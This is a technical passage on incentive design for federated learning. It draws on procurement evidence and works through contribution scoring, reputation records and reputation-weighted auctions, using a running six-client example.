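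The Turin data cannot show why performance got worse. Less reliable firms may have won more often, the same firms may have cut corners because they earned less, or some firms may have underestimated the job. In one theory that Decarolis discusses, firms differ in how much they lose by abandoning a contract. Those with little to lose offer prices that may not cover the cost of the work, then press the authority for more money. This form of under-bidding pays because the bid isn't the final price. A federated client usually can't renegotiate its price after winning, but it can deliver less than it promised.

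### Evidence from US military purchases

Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, could separate changes in which firms win from changes in how firms behave. They studied about 86,000 US military contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000, awarded between 2015 and 2019. Buyers almost always choose the lowest acceptable quote for contracts of this size, and they must normally advertise a contract on a public website if they expect it to exceed $25,000. The share of advertised contracts jumps from about 30% to 50% at that threshold, which lets the researchers estimate the effect of advertising.

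Advertising brought in about 2.3 more offers, compared with an average of 3.5, and lowered the price by 6%. It also raised the probability of a cost overrun by 7% and of a delay by 8%, which are evidently percentage points. Overruns are about 1.4 points more common just above the threshold for the advertising rule. Only 20 in every 100 contracts there are advertised because of the rule, which implies an effect of roughly 7 points on each of those.

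They then looked at firms with enough contracts to compare each firm with itself. For this group, advertising raised overruns by 7.6 points and delays by 5.0 points. After allowing for differences between firms, they estimated that advertising raised overruns by 2.2 points and reduced delays by 1.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero, though it still attracted 2.1 more offers. The same firm did about equally well whether or not the buyer had advertised, and the poorer results came from different firms winning. The margins of error are wide enough that some firms could also have done slightly worse under pressure, but the pattern fits adverse selection much better.

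The harm came almost entirely from the most complex quarter of purchases, such as medical services and housekeeping. There was no clear harm for goods that are easy to describe, such as fuel and lumber. Advertising nearly all the simple purchases and few of the complex ones would cut costs by an estimated 1.5%, or $104 million a year. A training job is hard to classify as simple or complex, because the server can specify the program exactly but can't easily describe good data in a way that a client could not fake.

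The study varies the number of bidders and doesn't directly compare high bids with low ones. The closest evidence comes from its statistical model of the bidding, in which firms with lower production costs tend to have larger overruns. In this model, the extra firms that advertising attracts have slightly lower costs and are considerably more prone to overruns.

### Evidence from day labor in Malawi

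A field experiment in rural Malawi compared the price people asked with the work they did. In *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack hired day laborers to sort beans by type and quality. According to PEDL, a research programme on businesses in low-income countries, each worker named the lowest rate per unit of work they would accept for a one-day job. A randomly generated offer then determined whether the worker got the contract and at what rate.

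Workers had no reason to misstate their minimum, because it didn't affect the rate they would be offered. Two workers with the same minimum could also receive different pay. Guiteras and Jack could therefore separate the effect of higher pay on a worker's effort from its effect on which workers it attracts.

Higher pay raised output but didn't attract more productive workers. Among men, those recruited at higher rates were less productive on average. In this market, a low asking price didn't indicate low productivity. Guiteras and Jack attribute this to flaws in the local labor market that stop workers from sorting themselves by skill.

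J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty, reports that the experiment also tested quality checks. Workers whose sorting was checked were more accurate but took 0.7 days longer to sort a 50 kg bag, and the checks did not change which workers the higher rates attracted.

The Malawi result weighs against those from Turin and the US military, but beans are easier to inspect than model updates. Crowdsourcing sites, paid data collection and rented computing would be closer comparisons for federated learning, because strangers there sell many small digital jobs. The evidence from roads, military supplies and beans justifies caution about low bids, but it doesn't show how many low-bidding clients are unreliable.

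### What federated experiments can tell

None of the federated auctions described so far was tested by comparing real clients' bids with the quality of their work. Zhou and colleagues simulated their clients' prices, and Yang and colleagues assumed the link between low cost and efficiency in their model. The reputation-based auction of Zhang, Wu and Pan and the SBRO-FL design also rely on simulated bids.

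A simulation that gives the lowest bids to clients with wrong labels can show how badly a price-only rule does in that case and how much a safeguard helps. It can't show that real low bidders have wrong labels, because the programmer chose which clients got them. If the programmer had given the wrong labels to the highest bidders instead, the same rule would do very well.

Real data on whether low bidders do worse work would have to come from a working auction that records both bids and contribution scores. Such data are scarce, and Kuo and colleagues' interviews suggest a reason. The federations they studied use contracts rather than bids, and almost nobody in them measures contributions.

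Even good records of past winners would not be enough to show whether low bidders do worse work. When Lopomo and colleagues applied their theory to Italian contracts, they had an estimate of how firms' costs were spread and the delays and overruns of the winning firms, but not the link between a firm's cost and its quality. They therefore tried every strength of link from 0 to 1. A plain auction was best with no link, but at full strength the best rule for society was to pick a firm at random.

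### Hiring some clients at random

A server can measure how bids relate to work quality by hiring a few clients without regard to price. An ordinary auction hires only the low bidders, so the server can't compare their work with that of the others. In the pool of six, a server that hires the three lowest bidders sees work only from D, E and F.

The check could work like this:

1. The server announces a maximum bid and collects bids as usual.
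2. Before looking at the prices, it draws a small number of clients at random from everyone who bid.
3. It fills the remaining places by auction among the other clients.
4. It pays each randomly drawn client the maximum bid, whatever that client asked for. It tells clients only afterwards who came in through the draw.
5. It scores every update, counts a client that drops out as a zero, and compares the drawn clients' scores with their bids.

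The draw doesn't depend on prices, so a client's bid affects only the auction, and a truthful auction stays truthful. Every drawn client receives the same payment, which covers its cost, so differences in pay can't explain differences in their scores.

Choosing one client at random adds little cost if the server hires many clients. Suppose it hires 20 per round at a payment of 4.0 each, with a maximum bid of 5.0. Filling one of those places at random and paying that client the maximum bid raises the total from 80 to 81, or 1.25%. The random client may also do worse work than the one it replaced, though if low bidders do worse work, it will usually do better.

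After 100 rounds the server has 100 scores. By the standard formula, about 85 independent scores give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between bids and scores. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with the same probability takes about 780. Repeated scores from the same few clients add much less information than scores from new ones, so a server with a small pool may never get a clear answer.

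To decide whether to stop favoring low bids, the server needs to know how much a client's value rises per unit of cost, which a correlation alone doesn't show. It therefore has to put a monetary value on good work. Suppose the draw eventually reaches all six clients in the pool and their scores match their reputations. If a perfect client is worth 10 to the server, A is worth 10, B is worth 9, and so on down to 1 for E and F. The best-fit line for these values against the bids rises by 2.4 per unit of cost. Assuming costs are evenly spread, that is above the threshold of 2, so price competition harms the server. If a perfect client is worth only 8, the line for the same clients rises by 1.9, and the server is slightly better off with the auction.

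A straight line can also hide where in the range of bids the problem occurs. Value rises from 3 to 10 between D and A, then falls to 8 at C even though C has the highest cost. Price competition among A, B and C would pick the right client. With enough scores, the server could find such patterns by averaging the scores within bands of bids.

The check works best alongside a truthful auction. Under pay-as-bid, each bid includes an unknown margin above cost, so the server can't compare scores with cost directly. Even in a truthful auction, a poisoner with something to gain outside it may bid zero despite a high cost, and scores alone can't distinguish it from a free-rider whose cost is near zero. The reason for a low bid matters little when the server is choosing clients, but it matters much more when choosing a remedy, because poisoners and free-riders respond differently to withheld pay.

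To also test whether higher pay would improve the work, the server can copy the Malawi design. It draws a random price for each selected client and hires the client at that price if the bid does not exceed it. Clients with the same bid then work for different pay. However, high bidders accept fewer of these offers, so the server collects fewer scores from the group it has the least information about.

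Random places can also attract abuse. An operator that registers a hundred fake clients gets a hundred chances at the maximum payment, so the server has to limit the draw to clients whose identity it can confirm. The mix of bidders can change too, once people learn that an auction pays well for little work. To notice this, the server has to keep a few random places open in every round.

If low bids are strongly linked to bad work, random hiring may be worth expanding beyond a test. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025) argue in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* that adding a lottery to public auctions can raise quality and reduce the risks of renegotiation and bid-rigging, particularly where institutions are weak.

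## Measuring reliability and keeping a reputation record

A server can hire a few clients at random to learn whether low bidders do worse work, but only if it can score that work. It can test how a client's update affects the model or compare the update with those of other clients. Most versions of both methods require the server to see each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of all updates, protects clients' privacy but prevents this kind of scoring.

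### Leaving one client out

To test updates, the server needs a validation set, meaning examples with known answers that it trusts and that no client trained on. After a round, it merges all the updates into a model $W$ and measures the model's error on these examples, the validation loss $L(W)$. It then merges them again without client $i$ to get $W_{-i}$. The client's score is

$$s_i = L(W_{-i}) - L(W),$$

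which is positive if the client's update makes the model better. Nobody has to train again. With 20 clients the server tests 21 models per round, so the cost grows in step with the number of clients.

*Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025) uses a similar comparison to set starting reputations. Before the main training begins, participants score one another by comparing models built with and without each participant's update.

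*VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) scores each client by how much its update lowers the server's validation loss. Lakas and Ferrag simulated 100 connected devices learning to recognise 15 kinds of network traffic, most of them attacks. Choosing clients by their past scores cut the number of rounds needed to reach 80% accuracy by up to 36%. Oort, a rival method that favours clients whose own training error is high, did not reach 80% within 100 rounds in several runs. A client's error can be high because its data are unlike everyone else's, so a high error doesn't mean its update will help the shared model. Lakas and Ferrag assume all clients are honest.

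The validation set is the hardest requirement, since the server may have little trustworthy data of its own. The effect of a single update is also small. If one of 20 updates raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, the model gets two more answers right on a validation set of 1,000 examples, which could easily be chance.

A good score doesn't rule out a poisoner either. Some poisoners plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign, so the model still answers ordinary validation examples correctly.

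### The Shapley value

Leaving one client out undervalues clients whose data overlap. If A and B hold much the same data, the model barely suffers when either leaves, so both get low scores, although losing both would be serious. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging what a client adds over every order in which the clients could have joined. Let $v(S)$ be the value of the model built from a set of clients $S$, and let $N$ be the full set of $n$ clients. Client $i$ then scores

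$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the clients in $S$ come before client $i$.

Suppose the server hires A, B and E from the pool of six. A and B have similar data, and E is a free-rider that returns the server's model unchanged, which pulls the average back towards the starting point. The server measures how many percentage points of accuracy each possible group of these three adds.

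| Updates merged | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 20 |
| E alone | 0 |
| A and B | 22 |
| A and E, or B and E | 14 |
| A, B and E | 19 |

Three clients can join in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 20. In one order it follows B alone and adds 2, and in another it follows E alone and adds 14. In the other two it comes last and adds 5. Its Shapley value is (20 + 20 + 2 + 14 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 11. B also gets 11, and E gets −3. The three values add up to 19, the gain from the whole group. Leave-one-out scoring, which counts only what a client adds to the other two, gives A and B 5 each and E −3.

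The number of possible groups doubles with each added client. Three clients form 8 groups, counting the empty one, while 10 form 1,024 and 20 form more than a million. Testing every group in every round is impractical for a large auction, so researchers estimate the value from a sample of groups or orders.

Even the estimates can take far longer than the training. *Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) timed three earlier methods over 100 rounds of training on images and found that they took about 9, 100 and 128 times as long as plain training. The paper's own method took about twice as long as plain training. It estimates both the immediate change in validation loss from each training example and the change that carries over into later rounds, since an early update alters the model from which everyone trains next. The method tracks both effects during a single training run and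 simplifies the mathematics of how one round's model depends on the last.

The saving has a drawback in an auction, because each client calculates the immediate effect of its own examples and could send the server false figures. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on clients with corrupted data, but that is a different problem from faked figures. The server would need the client's data to recalculate the figures itself.

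### Agreement with other clients

A server without a validation set can compare clients with one another. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* scores two clients by how often they give the same answer to the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions match. The questions can be unlabelled items from a public dataset. If no such dataset exists, each question can be whether a particular model weight should go up or down, and the server can read the answers from the clients' updates.

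Suppose each question has two equally common answers and every honest client is right 90% of the time. Two honest clients give matching answers to the same question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and to different questions with probability 0.5, so each scores 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. A free-rider scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 whether it guesses or always gives the same answer. A poisoner that reverses every answer scores 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.32.

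An older rule, Correlated Agreement, fails on the last case. It uses everyone's reports to estimate which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance, then rewards those pairs. If a client always swaps the two labels, the rule therefore treats its swapped answers as agreement and pays it in full. The newer rule rewards only identical answers. In a test with one client that reversed its update, only the newer rule paid that client less than the others.

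The method needs an honest majority, because two clients that both reverse their answers agree with each other perfectly. The proof that it tolerates any dishonest share below half applies to questions with two equally common answers and symmetric errors. It also assumes that honest clients make mistakes independently. If most hospitals in a network mislabel the same disease, a hospital that labels it correctly gets a lower score.

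Scoring takes little computation if the server compares each client with a fixed number of others, because the work then grows in proportion to the number of clients. Under the older rule, it grows with the square of that number. Comparing each client with four times as many others halves the random error in its score.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) also uses no validation set, partly because backdoors can pass validation tests. The server blends each update with its nearest neighbours, then selects a group of blended updates that are close to one another. A client whose blended update is selected counts as reliable for that round. In tests with 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, the design matched or beat existing defences against attacks designed to avoid detection.

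Their results also show that a client's record depends heavily on the filter behind it. When they combined their reputation model with other filters, the scores closely followed each filter's rates of correct and mistaken rejections. If a filter wrongly rejects an honest client in one round out of ten, that client's record will settle near 0.9 at best, while a careful poisoner's record will rise if the filter misses the poisoning.

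### Marking down unusual but correct data

Both kinds of score can penalise a client for having data that the others lack. Lakas and Ferrag give the example of a sensor on an industrial control network that sees mostly ransomware and backdoor attacks, while a gateway elsewhere sees mostly floods of junk traffic. They note that clients with rare but important data often get too few places.

Suppose a rare attack makes up 10 of the 1,000 examples in a validation set. One client's update teaches the model to catch 8 of the 10, when it caught none before, but also makes it get 10 more of the other 990 examples wrong. The model now gets two fewer answers right, so the client receives a negative score. The update may still be worth keeping if missing the attack does serious harm. The server can reduce this problem by giving rare cases more weight in the validation set, provided its operator knows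 which rare cases matter and has examples of them.

Agreement scores have the same weakness. In the example with two answers, a client with unusual data might be right on only 60% of the shared questions. It would then agree with an honest client 58% of the time and score 0.08, a quarter of what the others get.

In *MURIM*, Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) measured how often this kind of mistake leads a server to drop honest clients. They simulated 100 clients, including 10 "liars" that misreported their computing power or added more random noise to their updates than the server allowed. (Clients add a little noise to protect their privacy.) The server looked for liars by checking each client's speed and flagging contribution scores far from the rest. When all clients had similar data, it removed every liar and no honest client. The table shows the results on income data that differed between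 clients.

| Reliability required | Honest clients dropped (of 90) | Liars kept (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.10 excluded no honest clients and let through one or two liars. Raising it to 0.30 excluded one honest client in nine. The final model's accuracy did not fall steadily as the server excluded more honest clients, and it was highest at a threshold of 0.25, so wrongful exclusions may matter more to the clients than to the model. They would matter a great deal to a client whose future income depends on its record.

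Madabushi and colleagues partly compensate for the problem by giving more weight to updates that point in unusual directions when merging updates into the model. A poisoner's update may also point in an unusual direction, so this is safe only if the server has already removed the poisoners.

### Free-riders that want the model

Some free-riders want the trained model more than the fee. They are hard to identify in asynchronous training, where clients upload whenever they are ready and the server doesn't wait for slow ones. A client that has sent nothing for several rounds may be slow, or it may be collecting new versions of the model without contributing.

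*OPTION* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) charges clients for each download in credits, which they earn from verified contributions. The server sets the price at no less than the estimated cost of producing the same improvement, so that downloading without contributing brings no advantage. In simulations on three datasets, the scheme produced at least 23.97% more valid updates than rival schemes.

The server estimates an update's value from how much it improves test accuracy, so the server still needs reference data. The scheme also works best with clients that want the model. A client that only wants money will pay for the download if it expects to earn more by uploading a fake update that passes the check.

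### From scores to a reputation

A single round's score is too noisy to decide who gets the next job, so servers combine scores over time. The simplest method is a moving average. If a client has reputation $R$ and its latest score is $s$, its new reputation is

$$R' = \beta R + (1-\beta)s,$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. With $\beta = 0.95$, a free-rider that starts at 0.5 and scores zero every time takes 32 rounds to fall below 0.1. With $\beta = 0.8$ it takes 8. A lower $\beta$ catches cheats sooner but also makes an honest client's reputation swing more with every unlucky score.

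Bouchiha and Blanc start all clients at 0.5 with $\beta = 0.95$ and give recent rounds more weight as training goes on. After each task, they update a second, longer-term record, which changes slowly after good results and quickly after bad ones. With made-up weights of 0.9 on the old record after a good task and 0.5 after a bad one, a client at 0.8 that scores 1 rises only to 0.82. If it scores 0.2 instead, it drops to 0.5 and needs nine perfect tasks to get back to 0.8.

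In this scheme, a result counts as good if it at least equals the average reputation of all clients, regardless of the client's own past results. If the average is 0.5, a client with a reputation of 0.95 whose results slip to 0.6 will lose reputation slowly, because 0.6 still counts as good. The old record also counts for less when a client has completed few tasks, so a newcomer's first result may determine most of its reputation.

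Lakas and Ferrag multiply the average of a client's last five scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of times it has taken part, so the more experienced of two clients with the same recent scores ranks higher. The server gives unknown clients a chance by trying them in the opening rounds and later filling some places at random. SBRO-FL and the auction of Zhang, Wu and Pan also keep similar running records.

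### Bidding low to earn a record

In a truthful auction, a client gains nothing by under-bidding if each auction is independent. A reputation record links the auctions, so a client can accept a loss now to get better terms later.

Suppose that C, whose cost is 4.8, bids 4.0 for five rounds under pay-as-bid and does honest work. It loses 0.8 each round, or 4.0 in all. Its improved record then lets it win ten rounds at 5.3, earning 0.5 each round, or 5.0 in all, so it ends up 1.0 ahead. With only eight later rounds, it would break even.

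The plan also depends on the job lasting. If the training continues after each round with probability $\delta$, C expects to come out even when

$$0.8\,(1+\delta+\dots+\delta^4) = 0.5\,(\delta^5+\dots+\delta^{14}),$$

which holds at $\delta \approx 0.97$. A 3% chance of cancellation after each round is therefore enough to wipe out the profit. Clients have more reason to bid this way when the server promises a long job or when other servers accept the same record.

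The server doesn't necessarily lose by this. It pays C 73 over the 15 rounds, an average of 4.87 a round for work that costs 4.80. C's low bids may push out another good client for a while, but C does the work it promised.

The more serious danger is a client that earns a good record and then stops working. Suppose C has a reputation of 0.9 and the server hires only clients at 0.7 or above. C starts free-riding, which costs it 0.1 per round, and collects 5.3 per round. With $\beta = 0.95$ and a score of zero each time, C is hired for five more rounds and gains 26 in total. If the weight on its old record drops to 0.5 after a bad round, C is excluded after one round.

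Client C earns 5.2 from a single round of free-riding, more than it would make from ten rounds of honest work. A client whose reputation drops loses only its future profit, which a competitive auction keeps small. If the server has already paid, lowering the client's reputation quickly limits the damage but doesn't make honesty the better choice. Withholding payment when a client scores zero would do more to discourage free-riding.

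### How suppliers responded to ratings at an Italian utility

Real suppliers have behaved much as C's example suggests. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016, revised 2020) follows an experiment at Acea, which supplies electricity and water in and around Rome. In October 2007 Acea's engineers began scoring the contractors that maintain its power grid on 136 points of quality and safety, marking each point as compliant or not at randomly chosen worksites. That December Acea told the contractors that the scores would soon count in its auctions, which until then had been decided by price alone.

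The reputation index was the weighted share of points that a firm had passed in the previous 12 months, from 0 to 1. Acea planned to award each contract to the firm with the highest value of

$$0.75\left(1-\frac{\text{price}}{\text{reserve price}}\right) + 0.25 \times \text{index},$$

where the reserve price is the most Acea would pay. A firm that raised its index from 0.3 to 0.9 would gain as much as by cutting its price by 20% of the reserve price.

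Compliance rose from 25% before the announcement to more than 80% before the first auction under the new rule, in May 2010. It later stayed at about 90% for years. Essentially all active suppliers improved, most of all on the points that carried the most weight. Blackouts also became fewer and shorter compared with those of other Italian distributors, although the index didn't measure them. Water leaks, which the scheme did not cover, showed no such improvement.

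Decarolis and colleagues compared Acea's winning discounts with those that other Italian buyers received for similar work. Acea's discounts first rose by about 6% of the reserve price, while suppliers were building their records, and then fell by a similar amount once most suppliers had good records. The estimate of the rise is statistically strong, but the estimate of the fall is much less certain. Acea could audit only firms that had won a contract, so a firm had to win one to earn a rating. Decarolis and colleagues interpret the early discounts as competition for that chance.

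The most extreme bids, discounts of a third or more, disappeared after the announcement, even among firms that bid both before and after it. This suggests that the same firms had stopped planning to cut corners. Acea's suppliers that bid lower to earn a record also did better work, so a server that treated every unusually low bid as a warning would have misjudged them.

Acea held only 36 auctions under the new rule and then returned to price-only auctions, because its lawyers feared that the rule broke European procurement law. It kept the audits and gave inspectors the power to halt work until a contractor fixed serious violations. The lasting improvement may therefore be due as much to that power as to reputation.

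Decarolis and colleagues estimated the yearly benefit at €3.5 million to €5.3 million from fewer fatal accidents and €6.6 million from shorter blackouts. In the worst case they considered, higher prices cost Acea €2.2 million a year.

A 2023 update, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues), estimates that winners' costs rose with the better work while their profit margins shrank, which left prices about the same. In one of its theoretical examples, with a reserve price of 60, the winner's cost rises from 20 to 23 when ratings count and its margin falls from 20 to 14, so the buyer's price falls from 40 to 37. This can happen when firms differ in how easily they can earn a good rating, because ratings then change which firms compete closely with each other.

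They also see signs that cheaper firms had worse ratings, which would support the concern that low bidders are less reliable. The evidence is weak because better-rated firms offered larger discounts overall, and the link reverses only among firms with the same rank in the auction. If that rank reflects the combined score, a better-rated firm can offer a smaller discount and still finish in the same place, so the reversal would appear almost automatically.

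Acea's inspectors could see whether a worker wore a helmet, but a federated server has to infer whether a client did good work from small changes in a model. The less accurate that inference is, the less a client gains by working hard.

### Newcomers and fresh identities

Every reputation record needs a starting value. Acea gave any firm that inspectors had audited fewer than seven times in the past year the average index of the bidders in that auction, so a new firm was neither favoured nor shut out.

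Starting newcomers at the average reputation is riskier when clients can easily return under another name. In the pool of six, the average is 0.53, so D, E and F, with reputations of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, would all gain by registering again. They would also gain if newcomers started at 0.5. If newcomers start at 0.1, nobody in the pool gains from a new name, but the server treats a good newcomer just like a free-rider. The newcomer may have to under-bid to be selected until it has a record, which makes its bids look like those of the clients the server is trying to avoid.

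Repairing a bad record can take many more good rounds than starting again under a new name. One common formula, the beta reputation, counts $g$ good rounds and $b$ bad ones and sets the reputation at $(g+1)/(g+b+2)$. A newcomer starts at 0.5 and passes 0.7 after two good rounds. A client with ten bad rounds has a reputation of 0.08 and needs 25 good rounds to reach 0.7. If each past round's weight falls by 10% with every new round, it needs 11. Discounting old results faster gives clients less reason to change their names, but it also helps cheats that keep the same name.

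Extra identities can also distort the scores. Suppose that B in the Shapley example is a second name for A's operator, with nearly the same data. If only A and E took part, A's value would be 17. With the second name, the operator receives a total of 22.

A new identity has to cost a client more than it can earn with it, or clients with bad records will re-register under new names. Companies can't easily acquire a new legal identity, which helped Acea, but one person can register many phone accounts. The server can verify identities, give newcomers small jobs, or reserve a few places for them so that they don't have to underbid to get in.

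Servers could also share their records, so that a client barred by one can't move to another. *Should I Share or Should I Not?* (2025) models public buyers that share lists of barred contractors. It shows that when buyers sometimes misjudge quality, one mistaken penalty spreads to all of them, and contractors may see less point in doing good work. Suppose ten servers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly barring an honest client. If they share a list, the client has about a 40% chance of losing all ten customers.

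### Hiring gradually

Reputation is of little use at the start of a job, when most clients have none. *Hire When You Need to* (Tan, 2023) addresses this with GPS-AFL, which recruits clients over the course of training instead of all at once.

The server divides its budget evenly over the rounds and carries over what it doesn't spend. In the early rounds it knows little about the clients, so it hires only the lowest bidders. After each round it compares the model's improvement with a target. While the model is on track, the server keeps hiring as cheaply as it can. When progress falls short, it spends more and hires only clients with a reputation of at least 0.7. It calculates reputation with the beta formula, giving older rounds less weight. A client earns a good mark when the model it trained performs at least as well as the shared model it started from. Clients with poor records can still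 be hired in the cheaper phases and rebuild their reputations.

Tan simulated 80 rounds on three image datasets, with 60 clients for the first two and 20 for the third. The closest competing method was RRAFL, the reputation-based auction of Zhang, Wu and Pan.

| Images | Cost of RRAFL | Cost of GPS-AFL | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 396.91 | 358.87 | 9.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 386.99 | 290.60 | 24.9% |
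| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 375.46 | 238.88 | 36.4% |

Tan reports that GPS-AFL cost 33.65% less than RRAFL, the best rival, and had 2.91% higher utility, which is the value of the model's accuracy minus costs. But the 33.65% is how much more RRAFL cost than GPS-AFL. As a share of RRAFL's cost, the average saving is about 24%. Most of the advantage is in cost, since the two designs had nearly the same utility.

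Tan's claim that the auction is truthful doesn't hold up, because the payment rule is pay-as-bid. The proof assumes clients don't know the winning bid before the round ends, but the server publishes all the bids after every round, and clients can use them to guess the next winning bid.

The two phases also give clients a reason to bid low and raise their price later. A client can bid below cost in the cheap phase, complete two good rounds and pass the 0.7 threshold, unless the server discounts old rounds very heavily. When progress slows, the server hires clients above that threshold as long as the budget allows, without favouring cheaper ones. Tan's proof covers only one round at a time, so it does not account for this strategy.

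Later work from the same research group applies gradual recruitment to forward auctions, in which servers bid for clients, so clients don't win places by asking for less. In *Multi-Session Budget Optimization for Forward Auction-based Federated Learning*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) let a server recruit its clients over several training sessions. Their method determines how the server should spread its budget over those sessions.

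## Ranking clients by price per unit of reputation

Zhang, Wu and Pan's RRAFL auction (2021) ranks clients by dividing each client's bid by its reputation, and the server favours those with the lowest ratio. A client with a reputation of 0.5 must bid half as much as a client with a perfect reputation to rank equally. Tan later used RRAFL as the main comparison for GPS-AFL. Zhang, Wu and Pan's 2022 auction combines the same ranking with two limits on pay, one set by the auction and one applied after training.

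### The rules of the 2022 auction

Let $R_i$ be client $i$'s reputation, $b_i$ its bid and $B$ the server's budget.

1. The server works out each reputation from how much the client's past updates helped the model and how far it has earned trust. Reputations fall easily and recover slowly.
2. Clients send sealed bids, and the server sorts them by $b_i/R_i$, lowest first.
3. The server goes down the list and hires client $k$ as long as
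$$\frac{b_k}{R_k} \le \frac{B}{R_1+\dots+R_k}.$$
It stops at the first client that fails.
4. If $k$ is now the last client hired and $S$ is the group of winners, the server sets a single price per unit of reputation,
$$\rho^* = \min\left(\frac{B}{\sum_{j\in S}R_j},\ \frac{b_{k+1}}{R_{k+1}}\right),$$
and client $i$ is due $R_i\,\rho^*$.
5. After training, the server gives each winner's work a score $s_i$ and pays
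$$p_i = \min\left(R_i\,\rho^*,\ B\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\in S}s_j}\right).$$

Steps 3 and 4 are Singer's proportional-share rule with reputation in place of a seller's value. The price per unit of reputation never exceeds the budget divided by the winners' total reputation, so total payments never exceed the budget.

RRAFL lacks that limit. *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) gives RRAFL's price per unit of reputation as $b_{k+1}/R_{k+1}$ alone, the bid-to-reputation ratio of the first client turned away.

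### The six clients under the new ranking

The table applies the rules to the pool of six, with honest bids and a budget of 10.

| Client | Bid | Reputation | Bid per unit of reputation | Budget per unit of reputation so far | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | yes |
| B | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.26 | yes |
| C | 4.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 3.70 | no |
| D | 2.4 | 0.3 | 8.0 | | no |
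| F | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 | | no |
| E | 1.5 | 0.1 | 15.0 | | no |

The server hires A and B, the two clients with the best records. The price per unit of reputation is the smaller of 5.26 and C's 6.0, so the server pays A 5.26 and B 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. D, E and F, which won under the lowest-bid rule, now rank last.

At RRAFL's price of 6.0, the server would owe A 6.0 and B 5.4, a total of 11.4. To stay within its budget of 10, it would have to drop B and pay A 5.0, leaving half the budget unspent, whereas Singer's cap lets it keep both clients.

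### Why a false bid doesn't pay

Leaving aside the cut in step 5, $R_i\,\rho^*$ is the client's critical payment. Suppose a winner raises its bid while the others stay fixed. As long as its ratio stays below that of the first rejected client, the same group competes for the budget, and the winner keeps its place up to a ratio of $B/\sum_{j\in S} R_j$. If its ratio rises above the rejected client's, the total reputation used to test it also includes that client's. The rejected client failed the test with that same total, so the winner fails too, because its ratio is higher.

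Suppose C bids 3.0 although its cost is 4.8. Its ratio drops to 3.75 and it ranks first. The server hires C and A but rejects B, whose ratio of 5.0 exceeds the 3.70 limit. B's ratio now sets the price per unit of reputation, so C receives 0.8 × 5.0 = 4.0, which is 0.8 less than its cost. C's low bid also displaces B and reduces A's pay from 5.26 to 5.0.

C loses less here than the 2.4 it lost under the fourth-lowest-bid rule, because its good record brings it close to winning with an honest bid. A poisoner with C's record would therefore bid zero if it valued the damage at more than 0.8.

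### What the proof takes for granted

The truthfulness proof assumes that a client's performance doesn't depend on its bid, that clients don't collude, and that each client performs at least as well as its record. If any of these assumptions fails, honest bidding may no longer be the best choice.

When every score matches the client's reputation, step 5 changes nothing. A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9, so their shares of the budget are 5.26 and 4.74, as the auction promised. But if an unlucky round lowers B's score to 0.8, its share falls to 4.44, which is less than its cost of 4.5, and B loses money despite bidding and training honestly. A client that expects such cuts does better to bid somewhat above its cost, so that it wins only when the price leaves a margin for them.

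The server can't assume that performance is fixed either, since clients choose how hard to work after they win. Suppose A's cost is proportional to its score, so that a score of $s$ costs $4s$, and B scores 0.9 as usual. If A scores 1.0 or less, it gains

$$\frac{10s}{s+0.9} - 4s.$$

This is 1.26 at $s = 1$ but peaks at 1.60 at $s = 0.6$. A loses some pay by doing less, but it saves more in costs. Its only reason to do the full job is to protect its reputation, which matters only if it wants later work.

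Collusion is a problem even when every client works hard. If one operator runs both A and B, honest bids earn it 1.50 in total. It earns more by bidding 6.0 for B. The server then rejects B, losing one of its two good clients. The price rises to C's ratio of 6.0, and A alone earns 2.0.

### A free-rider with a clean slate

A newcomer, G, now joins, planning to free-ride. Its reputation starts at 0.5 and it truthfully bids its cost of 0.1, so its ratio is 0.2 and it ranks first. A still qualifies, but B does not, because its ratio of 5.0 exceeds the new limit of 10/2.4 = 4.17. The server hires G and A at B's ratio, so G is due 0.5 × 5.0 = 2.5.

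Suppose the server scores A's work at 1.0 and G's at 0.05. G's share of the budget is 10 × 0.05/1.05 = 0.48, which is about four fifths less than its original fee but still almost five times its cost. G profits from any score above about 0.01, and the server has lost B.

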